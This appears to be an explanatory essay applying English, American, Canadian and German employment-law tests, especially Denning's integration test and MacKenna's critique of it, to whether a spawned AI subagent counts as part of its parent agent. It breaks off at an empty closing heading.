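# The employment-law integration test and whether a spawned AI subagent is part of its parent

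## Employees, contractors and spawned AI subagents

Common-law countries such as England, the United States and Canada classify most people who work for pay as either employees or independent contractors. An employee, called a "servant" in older judgments, works for an employer under a *contract of service*. An independent contractor runs their own business and sells work, or the result of work, under a *contract for services*. A cook on a restaurant's payroll is an employee, while the plumber who comes to fix the restaurant's sink is an independent contractor, even if both are working in the same kitchen.

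Most disputes that reach a court are less clear than the examples of the cook and the plumber. For more than 150 years, judges have had to classify door installers, minicab drivers and many others who resembled employees in some ways and small businesses in others. They have developed several tests for this. Under the integration test, the answer depends on whether the person's work is part of the organization.

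A similar question has now come up in software. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task with little human involvement. Many agents can create other agents to do part of a task, and they can also call on agents that other companies run. It is not obvious which of these helpers count as part of the agent that uses them.

### What depends on the classification

Most of the early cases were about liability for wrongs. Suppose a delivery driver carelessly knocks down a cyclist. The driver is liable, whether an employee or an independent contractor. If the driver is an employee, the employer is liable too, even if it chose the driver with care and kept the van in good order. This legal responsibility for a wrong that another party committed is called *vicarious liability*. If the driver is an independent contractor, the company that ordered the delivery usually owes the cyclist nothing,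 so compensation may depend on whether the driver has insurance.

An employer normally deducts income tax from an employee's pay and makes social insurance contributions, while a contractor invoices the client and handles their own taxes. Companies, and sometimes workers, therefore have a reason to prefer the contractor label, and tax authorities have a reason to check whether it is accurate. In *Wiebe Door Services Ltd. v. M.N.R.* (1986), a Calgary company had an understanding with each of its door installers that he ran a separate business and would pay his own contributions. The Canadian revenue authorities billed the company anyway for unemployment insurance and pension contributions. The Federal Court of Appeal held that such an agreement does not settle a worker's status and that a court has to examine the facts.

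Labour rights also depend on the distinction between employees and contractors. Minimum wages, paid holidays and protection against unfair dismissal are primarily for employees, although British law extends some of them to a middle category called "workers". The distinction also affects who owns what a person makes. Under British copyright law, an employer is the first owner of what an employee writes in the course of the job, unless they have agreed otherwise. A freelancer who writes the same text keeps the copyright unless a contract transfers it.

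### The control test

The oldest of the tests is the control test, and its classic form comes from Baron Bramwell, an English judge, in *Regina v. Walker* (1858). He was distinguishing a servant from an agent in the legal sense, a person who acts on behalf of another (the "principal"). A principal, he said, may direct what the agent has to do, while a master also has "the right to say how it is to be done". Later courts applied the same contrast to contractors. A restaurant may tell a plumber to stop a leak but not how to do it, whereas it may tell its cook both what sauce to make and which whisk to use. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Canada still treated the right to give orders about how the work is done as the essential mark of employment.

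The Federal Court of Appeal found that the control test "has broken down completely" for highly skilled and professional workers, because their skills lie far beyond their employers' ability to direct. For example, a hospital manager can tell a surgeon which patients to operate on but lacks the expertise to tell her how. On a literal reading of the test, she would not be an employee, even though the hospital pays her salary and sets her hours.

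The same court noticed another weakness, which is less well known but more relevant to software. A client can control work through the terms of a contract as well as through orders on the job. Detailed specifications written in advance may constrain a contractor more tightly than a foreman's occasional instructions would, so a court that looked only for such instructions would underestimate the client's control.

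Judges therefore turned to other facts, such as who owned the tools and who stood to gain or lose money. In 1952 Lord Justice Denning proposed what lawyers now call the integration test, under which an employee's work is an integral part of the business, while a contractor's work is only accessory to it.

### How an agent spawns a subagent

The agents at issue here are language models that autonomously use tools in a loop, which is how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent. The model requests a tool, for example to run a web search or open a file. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to make its next request. The loop continues until the task is finished.

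A language model's *context window* is the text available to it when it produces its next output. It holds the user's instructions, the model's own earlier output and the results of its tools. Its size is limited, and long tasks fill it up. Anthropic explains in *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to its coding tool, that every file the model has read and every abandoned line of inquiry stays in the window, which slows the responses and raises their cost.

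A *parent agent* creates or directs other agents to do part of its task. A *subagent* does such a part under a brief from the parent, and *spawning* is a parent's creation of a subagent while the parent is running. Suppose a user asks an agent to organize a conference for two hundred people. The agent needs to compare forty possible venues, and the details of thirty-nine will be useless afterwards. It writes a brief giving the dates, budget, number of guests and format for the answer. The software then starts a new instance of a language model with that brief in a new context window, usually without the parent's conversation so far. The new instance also receives standing instructions and a set of tools, perhaps web search but not the user's email account. It searches and reads pages in its own loop, then returns a result, typically a short summary. Only the summary enters the parent's context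 window, so the details of the rejected venues don't take up space there. A parent can spawn several subagents to work in parallel, as the lead agent does in Anthropic's Research feature.

The conference agent might also contact a booking agent that a hotel chain runs on its own computers to reserve rooms. This is a *remote agent* because it existed before the call, someone else operates it, and it also answers other callers. To the parent, calling a remote agent can look almost the same as calling a spawned subagent, since in both cases the parent sends a message and gets an answer.

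Three facts about the helpers differ, or may differ.

*Shared context* is how much of the parent's text a subagent can see, and how much of the subagent's text the parent can see. A subagent may receive only the brief or a full copy of the parent's conversation. Sharing can be unequal, as when the venue subagent has the parent's brief but the parent never receives the forty web pages.

*Resource dependence* is the extent to which a subagent gets its computing budget, tools and credentials (passwords and keys for other systems) from its parent. The venue subagent uses the user's allowance and can access only what the parent's side allows. The hotel chain pays for its own booking agent and decides what the agent can access.

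*Task embedding* is the extent to which a subagent's work is useful only as a step in its parent's task. A shortlist of venues for particular dates and a particular budget is of little value to anyone else, unlike a booking system, which is useful to every traveller.

These facts come in degrees, and they can point in opposite directions within a single system. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the Claude Code manual, describes a subagent as having its own context window and instructions and independent permissions, which makes it sound like a separate worker. Another version of the page adds that the subagent's requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, much as an employee's expenses come out of the firm's budget.

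### Whether a subagent is an employee, and whether it is a part

The legal question of whether a subagent is anyone's employee is easy to confuse with the structural question of whether it is part of its parent agent or something the parent uses.

A spawned AI subagent cannot currently be its parent's employee in law. A contract of service needs two parties, and each must be a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity, such as a company, that has its own legal rights and duties. AI systems are neither. The most recent English authority is a Legal Statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court, in *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), describes the taskforce as an initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior civil judge of England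 and Wales. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce's position is that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot owe duties. An AI system therefore cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be vicariously liable.

Victims can still sue the company, which can be liable for its own carelessness in deploying a system. It can also be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI negligently, as the law firm HSF Kramer noted in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. The taskforce's statement does not bind judges, but it will probably carry weight with them. Courts have widely cited its earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, according to Whittaker in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*.

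American law reaches much the same place through agency, the body of rules on people who act for others. The standard summary is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). In its view, quoted in Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026), a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" but is an instrument of whoever uses it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the reasons. Legal agency arises when one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control, and software cannot agree to anything, pay damages or go to prison. Kolt points out that the Restatement qualifies its view with the words "at present", and he lists scholars on both sides of whether it should change. Some of that scholarship uses employment as the model. Anat Lior (2020) has drawn an analogy with *respondeat superior*, the American name for the rule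 that makes employers answer for their employees, and Mihailis Diamantis (2023) has proposed a "labor model" of corporate liability for AI. Proposals like these concern which company should pay, and they do not need the software to have a contract with anyone.

Without legal personhood, an AI system cannot make a contract on its own account either. When software concludes a deal, the deal legally belongs to a person or company behind it. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) discuss the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which concerned cryptocurrency trades made by algorithms. They read it as holding that the company that deployed the algorithm bore the consequences whether or not any human had foreseen the particular trades. They also report that no legal system has yet given personhood to an AI system. The nearest exception they found is the decentralized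 autonomous organization, a body that runs largely on automated rules, which Wyoming and the Marshall Islands allow to take legal form. This recognition applies only to the organization, not to any software inside it.

The legal position could change. At least four American states have prohibited AI personhood, according to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), while Delaware is moving the other way. Its officials have drafted a law for companies run by an AI agent instead of a human manager. Such a company could own assets and bring lawsuits, and lawmakers may take up the draft in January 2027, according to WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*. The law was still a proposal in November 2026, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). If it passes, some AI agents will run companies that are legal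 persons, but a subagent that one of those agents spawned to compare venues for ten minutes would still have no company of its own.

So in law, neither the venue subagent nor the hotel chain's booking agent is an employee or an independent contractor. That is correct, but it doesn't distinguish the two, and there are practical reasons to do so. Suppose the user let the conference agent use the guest list but told it not to share the list with outsiders. Copying the list into the venue subagent's brief looks like use, while sending it to the hotel chain's agent looks like sharing. Anyone who thinks so has already taken a view, without relying on the law of personality, on the structural question of whether each agent is part of the conference agent.

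Definitions of "AI agent" do not settle whether a subagent is part of its parent. Blycha and colleagues use the term both for an agent created by another agent and for a system of several agents acting together. On that usage, the venue subagent is an agent, and so is the whole made up of the parent and its subagents. Both descriptions are reasonable, but neither shows where the parent ends.

Employment law is useful here because courts have repeatedly had to draw this kind of boundary for people and name the facts on which they drew it. Kolt sets a precedent by using the law of agency as "an analytic lens" on AI agents without claiming that it applies to them in court. The tests of employment can likewise supply candidate criteria, some of which translate easily to subagents. The Calgary installers owned their trucks and most of their tools, and the corresponding fact about a subagent is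 its resource dependence. Denning's contrast between integral and accessory work is close to task embedding.

Shared context has no obvious counterpart in employment law. The closest is probably the employer's right, under Bramwell's test, to say how the work is done. A parent agent that receives only a summary cannot correct its subagent's method during the work, but it can specify the method in the brief in as much detail as it likes, which is how a client controls a contractor.

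## Stevenson Jordan v Macdonald and Evans (1952): the integration test

Denning set out the integration test in a dispute over who owned the copyright in a book. Its author, a management engineer who advised companies on how to run their operations, had worked for Stevenson, Jordan & Harrison, first as an employee and later as an executive officer. The book drew on what he had learned there. He assigned the copyright to a publisher, Macdonald & Evans, but died before the book came out. His former firm sued to stop publication.

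The firm claimed that the book disclosed confidential material and that the engineer had never owned the copyright, so could not assign it. The copyright claim depended on the Copyright Act 1911, which, like today's law, made the employer the first owner of what someone wrote on the job under a contract of service. According to a digest that spells the case name *Stephenson Jordan and Harrison Limited v Macdonald and Evans*, the firm won an injunction and the publishers appealed. The Court of Appeal decided the case in December 1951, but lawyers date it 1952, the year of the law report.

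The confidentiality claim failed for lack of evidence. Denning thought the engineer had only put together the know-how of his profession and had disclosed no trade secrets. The three judges divided the copyright in the book between the publishers and the firm. Most of the book came from public lectures that the engineer had given outside the scope of his job, so the copyright in those parts was his and had passed to the publishers. He seemed to have written some of the text after he left the firm. One section used material from an assignment he had carried out as the firm's employee, so the copyright in that section belonged to the firm. The publishers could cut it out and print the rest.

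### Denning's formula and his three pairs

To divide the book, the judges had to distinguish a contract of service from a contract for services. Denning began with the control test, as Mr Justice Hilbery had stated it in a 1947 hospital case. Denning thought a contract of service was often easy to recognize, but that it was hard to say where the difference lay. So he listed some jobs he expected everyone to classify the same way and looked for what the employees among them had in common.

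Denning said that one feature "seems to run through the instances". An employee belongs to the business and does his work as "an integral part" of it. A contractor's work, "although done for the business, is not integrated into it" and "is only accessory to it". The test became famous, but Denning worded it cautiously. He was describing a pattern in his examples and did not list any facts that make work integral, so much of the test's meaning has to come from the examples. He gave three pairs, each with an employee and a contractor who do similar work.

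The first pair was a ship's master and a ship's pilot. Control does little to separate them, because an owner on shore cannot tell either of them how to handle the ship. But the master runs the ship from day to day for the whole voyage, including its crew, cargo and timetable, while the pilot guides it through a difficult harbour approach and then leaves to sell the same service to another ship. Lord Wright, in a judgment that the Federal Court of Appeal quoted in *Wiebe Door*, noted that a charterer can direct where a ship goes, yet the master generally remains the shipowner's employee. So a person may take directions from one business while being part of another.

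The second pair was a chauffeur and a "taxi-man". A passenger has about the same control over both, since each will drive to the address he is given and usually follow directions along the way. But a chauffeur's driving is an ongoing part of a household or company, and he is still at work while waiting in the car, whereas a taxi driver's connection with the passenger ends with the trip.

A taxi driver may also be an outsider to the business that owns the taxi. In 1910, a widow claimed compensation from a cab company after her husband, who had injured his hand when an engine back-fired, died of blood poisoning. The trade magazine Commercial Motor reported in its *Motorcab Topics* that she won £249 in the county court but lost on appeal, because the Master of the Rolls, the senior judge in the Court of Appeal, held that a taxicab driver was not a servant within the meaning of the Act. The magazine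 explained this partly by the fact that owner and driver made a separate contract for each day. Integration has to be tested against a particular business, so a driver could be a contractor to his passengers and still be an employee of the cab company, if the company ran its cabs differently.

The third pair, a staff reporter and an outside contributor to a newspaper, is the closest to the engineer's situation. Their articles may appear side by side, and the editor can shorten both. But the reporter goes where the editor sends him and helps fill the paper day after day, while the contributor supplies a finished article and may offer the next one to a rival newspaper.

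In each of Denning's pairs, the employee's work belongs to the continuing operation of one business, while the contractor comes to that business from outside, for a time, and has other customers. Denning did not spell out these facts about the contractors, but it is hard to see what else his pairs have in common. The kind of work is nearly the same within each pair, and the contractor's work can matter just as much as the employee's. A ship without a pilot may run aground, and on some days the contributor's article may be the main reason people buy the paper. "Accessory" therefore cannot mean dispensable. That misreading is easy to make, and a Canadian tax judge later made it, which is why the Federal Court of Appeal preferred to look at integration from the worker's side.

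### The hospital cases

The control test had caused the most trouble in hospitals, whose managers cannot tell a surgeon how to operate. In *Hillyer v St Bartholomew's Hospital* (1909), the Court of Appeal accordingly took the view that a hospital promised its patients competent doctors and nurses but was not liable for their mistakes in the operating theatre. Judges later held hospitals liable for some of their staff but still used control to draw the line. The 1947 case that Denning cited, *Collins v Hertfordshire County Council*, concerned a patient who died after an injection of the wrong drug. Hilbery held the council liable for the resident junior doctor but not for the visiting surgeon. A patient's chance of compensation could therefore depend on which doctor had been careless.

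Denning heard *Cassidy v Ministry of Health* (1951) some months before the dispute about the book. Mr Cassidy went into hospital to have two stiff fingers treated. According to *Case Brief*, a summary for law students, he was operated on by Dr Fahrini, whom the hospital employed full-time as an assistant medical officer. Dr Fahrini, the nurses and a junior "house doctor" cared for Cassidy while his hand was in a splint. When the splint came off, the hand was useless.

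The Court of Appeal held the Ministry, which ran the hospital, liable for its doctors' negligence. Denning reasoned that a hospital takes on a duty to treat a patient with reasonable care when it accepts him. Because an institution has "no ears to listen through the stethoscope" and "no hands to hold the surgeon's knife", it can fulfil that duty only through its staff. He said an employer is liable for its staff's negligence because it chose them for the task and can dismiss them. Control over the way they work could not be the reason, because employers often lack the knowledge to exercise it.

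He made an exception for a doctor whom the patient had selected. Such a doctor may be just as skilled as the staff and may operate in the same theatre with the same instruments and nurses, but the hospital did not choose him to carry out its own undertaking to the patient. This is already close to the contrast between the master and the pilot, because the patient's own surgeon, unlike a staff surgeon, does his own work on the hospital's premises.

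*Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) took the same approach to people on the edge of a hospital's staff. According to the judgment on BAILII, two men were left paralysed after spinal anaesthetics for minor operations at a Chesterfield hospital on the same day in October 1947. They lost their case because nobody at the time could have known that a contaminant could seep through invisible cracks in the glass ampoules. But the judges would have held the hospital responsible for any negligence by the visiting anaesthetist, who also had a private practice. Lord Justice Morris, who had sat with Denning in *Stevenson Jordan*, described the hospital's anaesthetists as members of its organization, engaged to do what it had itself undertaken to do. A visiting specialist would have been a doubtful case under the control test.

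The integration test is easy to apply to hospitals, because treating patients is plainly their business. It is harder to apply when people disagree about what an organization's business is. A company that sells concrete, for example, may or may not also be in the business of delivering it.

### "Part and parcel of the organisation"

Denning gave the test its best-known wording in 1952, in a case about a wartime gold deposit. A Dutch bank had placed gold in London before the war. After Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, British law treated the country as enemy territory. The Board of Trade transferred the gold to the Custodian of Enemy Property, a public official who held such assets, and he sold it for £2 million. In *Bank Voor Handel En Scheepvaart NV v Slatford*, the bank sued him for the gold's present value. Judging from the headnote of the House of Lords' *Bank voor Handel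 en Scheepvaart N.V. v. Administrator of Hungarian Property* (1954), one of the questions that followed was whether the Custodian's income from investing the property was exempt from tax. The Crown does not ordinarily pay income tax, so the answer depended partly on whether the Custodian was a servant of the Crown.

In this context, Denning said that the test of being a servant "does not rest nowadays on submission to orders" but "depends on whether the person is part and parcel of the organisation".

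The sentence that employment lawyers quote most often came from a tax dispute. The question was whether the Custodian, a public official, belonged to the state closely enough to share its tax position, not whether he could claim wages or had a contract of service. An official who holds property under an Act of Parliament may receive few orders from a minister and still be part of the government, which explains why Denning's test did not depend on orders. His change from "business" in his earlier wording to "organisation" made the test wider and vaguer, and it may have the same explanation, since the Crown is not a business in the ordinary sense.

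Courts no longer treat the integration test as complete. HMRC's *Guide to determining status*, a manual for staff of the British tax authority, treats it as one factor pointing to employment, after later judges, including Mr Justice MacKenna in 1967, found the phrase too unclear to decide cases alone. The manual helps show which facts judges now consider. In *Future Online Ltd v Foulds*, a tax case from the early 2000s, the tribunal found that a Mr Roberts was part and parcel of EDS, the company on whose project he worked. He answered to an EDS manager, belonged to a team that managed other people, took part in discussions about who should do what, and attended meetings with EDS's own managers. A marketing expert who gives occasional advice for a fee would do none of these things.

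HMRC cautions about the word "organisation", because a violinist may be part and parcel of an orchestra without being an integral part of the organisation that runs it. A person can therefore be part of a team but not of the body it belongs to, so a finding about membership of one does not settle membership of the other.

### One man, two kinds of work

The decision about the book shows that the test can divide one person's work, as well as distinguish chauffeurs from taxi drivers. The engineer had one profession and, for the relevant period, one employer, yet the court treated only some of his writing as part of the firm's work. When he wrote up material from an assignment, he was doing the firm's work. His public lectures were also useful to the firm as advertising, but in Denning's view they were accessory to his job and not part of it.

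Denning had a precedent for this in *Byrne v Statist Co* (1914), where a member of a newspaper's permanent staff had translated a speech for the paper in his own time and for separate pay. The court held that he owned the copyright in the translation. He did his ordinary work as part of the business but translated the speech as a contractor, even though the paper printed both.

The judges could give different answers for different chapters partly because the Copyright Act required an answer about each piece of writing. A court deciding whether someone may claim unfair dismissal usually needs a single answer about the whole relationship, because dismissal ends the whole job. The case establishes that a person's general position in an organization does not determine whose work a particular task was, but it does not establish that every employee's status changes from hour to hour.

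The same reasoning can favour the employer throughout, as in the High Court's *Penhallurick v MD5 Ltd* (2021). Michael Penhallurick worked for MD5, a company that examines computers for the police. He had devised a method for starting up a copy of a suspect's computer without altering the original, and at MD5 he wrote software that automated it. He later claimed the copyright in the software, saying he had done much of the programming at home, on his own machine and in his own time.

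Judge Hacon had a list of seven possible factors, including the place and hours of work, who provided the materials and whether the work was "integral" to the business, but he declined to count how many pointed each way. Writing this software was the central task MD5 paid Penhallurick for from late January to March 2007, which was a very strong sign that he wrote it in the course of his employment. Once the task was clearly part of the job, it generally made no difference where he did it or whose computer he used. The user guide, which he said he had written in evenings and lunch breaks, also belonged to MD5, because its purpose was to help customers use MD5's product. The method itself was older than the job. When Penhallurick left, he and MD5 made an agreement that gave MD5 exclusive rights to his methodologies, including earlier ones, and the judge read this as recognition that he had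 created them before he joined. As with the engineer's book, whether something was made in the course of employment depended on the particular piece of work.

A subagent can also do several pieces of work. Suppose the conference agent keeps its venue subagent running after the shortlist is finished and asks it to check the chosen building for wheelchair access. Then an agent working for a different user asks the same subagent which venues in the city hold more than five hundred people. On the reasoning of *Stevenson Jordan*, the subagent is part of the conference agent when it draws up the shortlist and checks the access, but an outside helper to the other agent when it answers that agent's question. Its model, tools and standing instructions are the same throughout, and the first user may be paying for all three tasks. The only change is whether the task is part of the conference agent's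 work. The two kinds of work are not fully separate, because the first user's dates and budget are still in the subagent's context window when the other agent's question arrives. The engineer also carried knowledge from one kind of work to the other, and the court accepted this because he had given away no secrets. There is no such assurance with a subagent unless its designers restrict what it can pass on or start a new one for each task.

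## Ready Mixed Concrete (1967): the objection to "part and parcel"

Concrete has to reach a building site before it sets, but the Ready Mixed group tried to keep making it separate from delivering it. In 1959, dissatisfied with its outside haulage firm, the group introduced a scheme under which drivers bought their own lorries and carried its concrete for a fee. By November 1965 it had 709 of these owner-drivers. The High Court case *Ready Mixed Concrete (South East) Ltd v Minister of Pensions* (1967) concerned one of them, Thomas Latimer. In his judgment, Mr Justice MacKenna made the best-known criticism of Denning's phrase "part and parcel".

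The Minister of Pensions had decided that Latimer was an employee and that his local Ready Mixed company owed one week's social insurance contribution for him. The company appealed, and Latimer supported the appeal.

### The owner-driver's contract

Latimer had worked in the company's yards as an employee before he became an owner-driver in 1963. Two years later he signed a new contract lasting almost five years and bought a Leyland lorry on hire purchase, paying 48 monthly instalments to a finance company in the same group. Ready Mixed Concrete fitted the lorry with a concrete mixer worth about £2,000, which it continued to own.

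The driver had to paint the lorry in the company's colours, wear its uniform and make the lorry available at any time of day or night. He promised to carry out all reasonable orders from the company's staff "as if he were an employee", and he could not carry goods for anyone else. The company could choose who did any major repairs, and an accountant it approved had to prepare his accounts.

The company paid him 8 shillings and 6 pence per cubic yard of concrete for the first mile and 1 shilling and 1 penny for each further mile. From this he paid for fuel, insurance and upkeep, including most of the wear on the company's mixer. Under his previous contract he had received £4,204 in the year to June 1964 and kept £3,327 after expenses. The next year he received £308 more but kept £1,323 less. The new contract limited the risk of low earnings with a guaranteed minimum of £1,500 a year, which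 was reduced in proportion if the lorry and a driver were unavailable for more than 85 days.

With the company's consent, Latimer could send another competent driver in his place and pay that driver's wages. But the company could reject the substitute, and it could require Latimer to drive on any day unless he had a reason that would have excused an employee. The nine owner-drivers at his plant in Crayford, Kent, shared a relief driver, whom they paid £25 a week. The High Court's reported judgment, *Ready Mixed Concrete (South East) Ltd v Minister of Pensions* (1968), adds that they paid him even in weeks when nobody needed him, and that a few owner-drivers in the group had an interest in more than one lorry and employed drivers themselves.

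In the busy months the company also employed three or four drivers under ordinary contracts of service. They worked fixed hours for an hourly wage, followed the routes the plant manager gave them and did other jobs around the plant when there was nothing to deliver. The owner-drivers chose their own routes and had no set hours.

These two groups could be a fourth pair alongside Denning's three, but the integration test does not clearly separate them. The seasonal drivers did whatever the plant needed, which suggests they were part of it. But Latimer had worked with the company for seven years and had no other customers, whereas Denning's pilot, taxi driver and newspaper contributor could all sell their services elsewhere.

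### The three conditions

MacKenna held that a contract of service exists if three conditions are met. The worker must agree to provide his own work and skill in return for pay. He must also agree, expressly or by implication, to enough control by the other party to make that party his master. The other terms of the contract must be consistent with its being a contract of service.

Lawyers pay so much attention to substitutes because a contract of service requires personal work. In MacKenna's view, a person who is free to do a job himself or through someone else does not have a contract of service, although a limited or occasional power to delegate may be compatible with one. A nurse who may swap a shift with a colleague is still an employee. Latimer's freedom to send a substitute was limited too, and MacKenna did not rest his decision on it alone.

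MacKenna defined control broadly, to include what the worker does, how, by what means, when and where. The right to control matters, whether or not anyone uses it. The Minister had found that if anyone from the company had told Latimer how to drive, he would have told that person to mind his own business. MacKenna considered this finding irrelevant.

The outcome depended on whether the other terms were consistent with employment, and MacKenna gave examples. A builder who supplies his own plant and materials has a building contract, even if he must do all the work himself and accept close supervision, because he is selling a finished thing for a price. A labourer who brings a few simple tools is still an employee, as is a worker who must provide his own transport, if the transport is incidental to the work. But when someone undertakes to carry another's goods and supplies everything needed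 to do so, the customer is buying the transport itself.

MacKenna found support in an Australian case about a drover, a man who moves cattle overland. The drover had agreed to obey all lawful instructions on a journey with 317 cattle, but he supplied the men, horses and food and earned a fixed sum for each animal he delivered. The court held that he was an independent contractor despite his promise to obey.

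On the same reasoning, MacKenna decided that Latimer had a contract of carriage (a contract to transport goods). Latimer owned the main asset, had to keep a lorry and driver available at his own expense, and stood to gain or lose by the business. He was also free enough to count as independent, since he could choose his fuel supplier, hire someone to maintain the lorry, and hire a driver for days when the company did not require him to drive. MacKenna did not think the company's supervision changed this, because a man who agrees to run his business efficiently can still be running his own business.

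That is a fair answer on the accounts and the repairs, but it does less to explain how a man who was allowed only one customer and guaranteed minimum earnings was in business for himself. MacKenna's best support on this point was *Silk*, in which the United States Supreme Court had treated truck owners as small businessmen even though some of them could haul for only one company.

### The circularity objection

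Reviewing the earlier cases, MacKenna said that Denning's sentence about the Custodian of Enemy Property "raises more questions than I know how to answer". He asked what it means to be part and parcel of an organisation, whether everyone who fits that description is a servant and, if only some are, what distinguishes them from the others "if it is not their submission to orders".

Denning had proposed that being part of the organisation, rather than submitting to orders, makes someone a servant. This works only if everyone who is part of an organisation in his sense is its servant, which seems to be false. A partner in a law firm is as much a part of it as anyone, but she is one of its owners and nobody employs her. A charity's volunteers can also be part of it without being employees. A court therefore needs some further fact to distinguish servants from other members, and the obvious candidate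 is that servants take orders. But relying on that fact returns the court to the control test. The court could instead narrow "part and parcel" to cover only servants, but then the test would be circular, because nobody could apply it without already knowing who was a servant.

This is a strong objection to Denning's wording, since he said that being a servant "depends on" being part of the organisation, but a weaker objection to using integration as evidence. In his last question, MacKenna seems to assume that only submission to orders could separate servants from other members, but his own judgment contains an alternative, which is to ask who owns the assets and bears the risk. The partner shares the law firm's profits and losses, while a salaried solicitor does not. A court can ask about integration and then about risk, without returning to orders.

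Some of MacKenna's criticism also applies to his own conditions. He required enough control to make the hirer a master, but did not say how much that is. A judge who asks whether the other terms are consistent with a contract of service must already have some idea of what such a contract looks like. MacKenna conveyed that idea through examples, as Denning had done, but he also gave a reason with them. If the customer is paying mainly for the equipment, the contract is probably not one of service, and a court can apply this to occupations that neither judge mentioned.

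MacKenna said he could not answer the questions Denning's sentence raised, but could cite it in support of his opinion that "control is not everything". This mattered to the result, because on control alone Latimer's promise to obey reasonable orders might have been enough to make him an employee. Denning was prepared to find that a worker was a servant even where the employer could give few useful orders, as with a surgeon. MacKenna, by contrast, thought control was always necessary but not sufficient, so he could find that a worker was a contractor even where the hirer could give many orders.

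### One factor among several

In *Lee Ting Sang v Chung Chi-Keung* (1990), an appeal from Hong Kong, the Privy Council also distanced itself from integration as an overall test, according to HMRC. A mason had claimed compensation for an injury on a construction site. He worked mainly for one subcontractor, who paid him by the piece or by the day and did not supervise him. The judges preferred the own-account question from *Market Investigations*, which asks whether the worker performs the services as a person in business on their own account. The mason had no such business, and the judges held that he was an employee.

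*Hall v Lorimer* concerned a freelance vision mixer, who switches between cameras during a television programme. His work had no use outside the programme, and he did it in the studio alongside the rest of the crew. He was still self-employed, largely because he worked for many production companies. MacKenna's second question was about people like him, who fit closely into an organisation's work without being its servants.

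Mr Justice Mummery, who heard the case in 1992, warned against running through a checklist. *Professional Game Match Officials Ltd v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), a First-tier Tribunal decision about football referees, quotes his advice that a judge should build up a picture from the details, then stand back and consider the whole. Mummery treated integration as one of those details. He combined Denning's two formulas into a single optional question, saying that it "may also be relevant" to ask whether the worker is accessory to the hirer's business or part and parcel of its organisation.

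The courts have since made the question more concrete. In *Future Online Ltd v Foulds*, the case of the project worker at EDS, the tribunal also noted that colleagues expected him to be available to give advice and help. Mr Roberts worked through a service company, so the issue was whether he would have been an employee if he had contracted directly. HMRC's *Considering the evidence*, another page of its manual, cites this case and *Netherlane Ltd v York* for the view that a worker who manages a team and reports to a manager is likely to be an integral part of the organisation, which HMRC considers a strong pointer to employment.

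Facts like these partly answer MacKenna's objection. Reporting to a manager means being under someone's control, but managing other people or being available to help colleagues does not, and an outside supplier would seldom do either. HMRC's example of an outsider is a mechanic who comes from another site when a firm's office equipment breaks down. Its example of the orchestra violinist also fits Latimer, who could have been part of the delivery operation at Crayford without being part of the company that made the concrete.

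### Football referees and the control test today

The leading modern authority on control is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs v Professional Game Match Officials* (2024). Professional Game Match Officials (PGMOL) supplies referees for the main English football competitions. Some are full-time employees, but the case concerned others who refereed in their spare time. They could refuse a match, or withdraw without penalty at any time before they arrived at the ground. HMRC claimed that each match was a short contract of employment.

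The company could not direct a referee's decisions during a match. The Supreme Court held that an employer need not have the legal right or practical ability to intervene during the work, as long as there is a "sufficient framework of control". Here the framework included the referees' duties from accepting a match to submitting a report. According to *Employment Status of Part-Time Football Referees* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, it also included the company's power to stop offering them matches. A contract of employment still requires control, but the threshold is fairly low, and meeting it does not settle the worker's status. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal for an overall assessment.

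The *Cambridge Law Journal* note criticized the Supreme Court for giving little weight to integration and suggested that the Court's findings on control might make it hard for the First-tier Tribunal to decide against employment. The tribunal did so in May 2026 and said the case was not finely balanced.

The part-time referees wore the company's kit, attended its conferences, worked with its coaches and appeared on its organization charts, and some had been on its list for 16 or 17 years. The tribunal called this "operational involvement" and distinguished it from integration into the organization. The referees got their professional status from the Football Association, which registered and disciplined them, and they took no part in the company's management. The full-time referees, by contrast, were integrated, because they had to be available and attend training in a way the part-timers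 did not.

This is hard to reconcile with Denning's original wording. The company existed largely to provide referees, so refereeing can hardly have been accessory to its business. The part-timers' lack of a management role doesn't show much, since most employed cooks and cleaners have none either. The tribunal asked whether the referees were integrated "in the employment sense" and used acknowledged employees as its standard, which comes close to the circularity that MacKenna had complained about. The most informative difference it found was that the full-timers had to make themselves available, which is good evidence of employment whether or not we call it integration.

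The tribunal treated the ban on sending a substitute as neutral, because football's rules require every referee to be individually accredited. A broad right to substitute is strong evidence against employment, but the lack of one may only reflect the nature of the work. A portrait painter, for example, usually cannot send a substitute but is seldom the sitter's employee.

HMRC has decided not to appeal, according to ContractorCalculator's *HMRC ends decade-long PGMOL battle by abandoning further appeal* (2026). The tribunal's decision does not bind other tribunals, but the Supreme Court's ruling on control does.

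### The German statutory indicator

Section 7 of the Fourth Book of the German Social Code, which governs social insurance, defines employment as work that is not self-employed, particularly in an employment relationship. Its two indicators of employment are working according to instructions and being integrated into the work organization of whoever gives them.

German courts therefore weigh both orders and integration in an overall assessment, whereas Denning's sentence seemed to require a choice between them. Neither indicator is conclusive. The term "work organization" is also narrower than Denning's "organisation". It concerns how people do the work together, including the shifts, premises and teams, much of which the English tribunal discounted as operational involvement. In 2019 the Federal Social Court held that freelance doctors who work in hospitals are normally employees for social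 insurance purposes, even though nobody gives them detailed instructions about treatment, because they work within the hospital's organization and with its staff and equipment. The statute contains no rule for cases where the two indicators conflict.

### Subagents and tools

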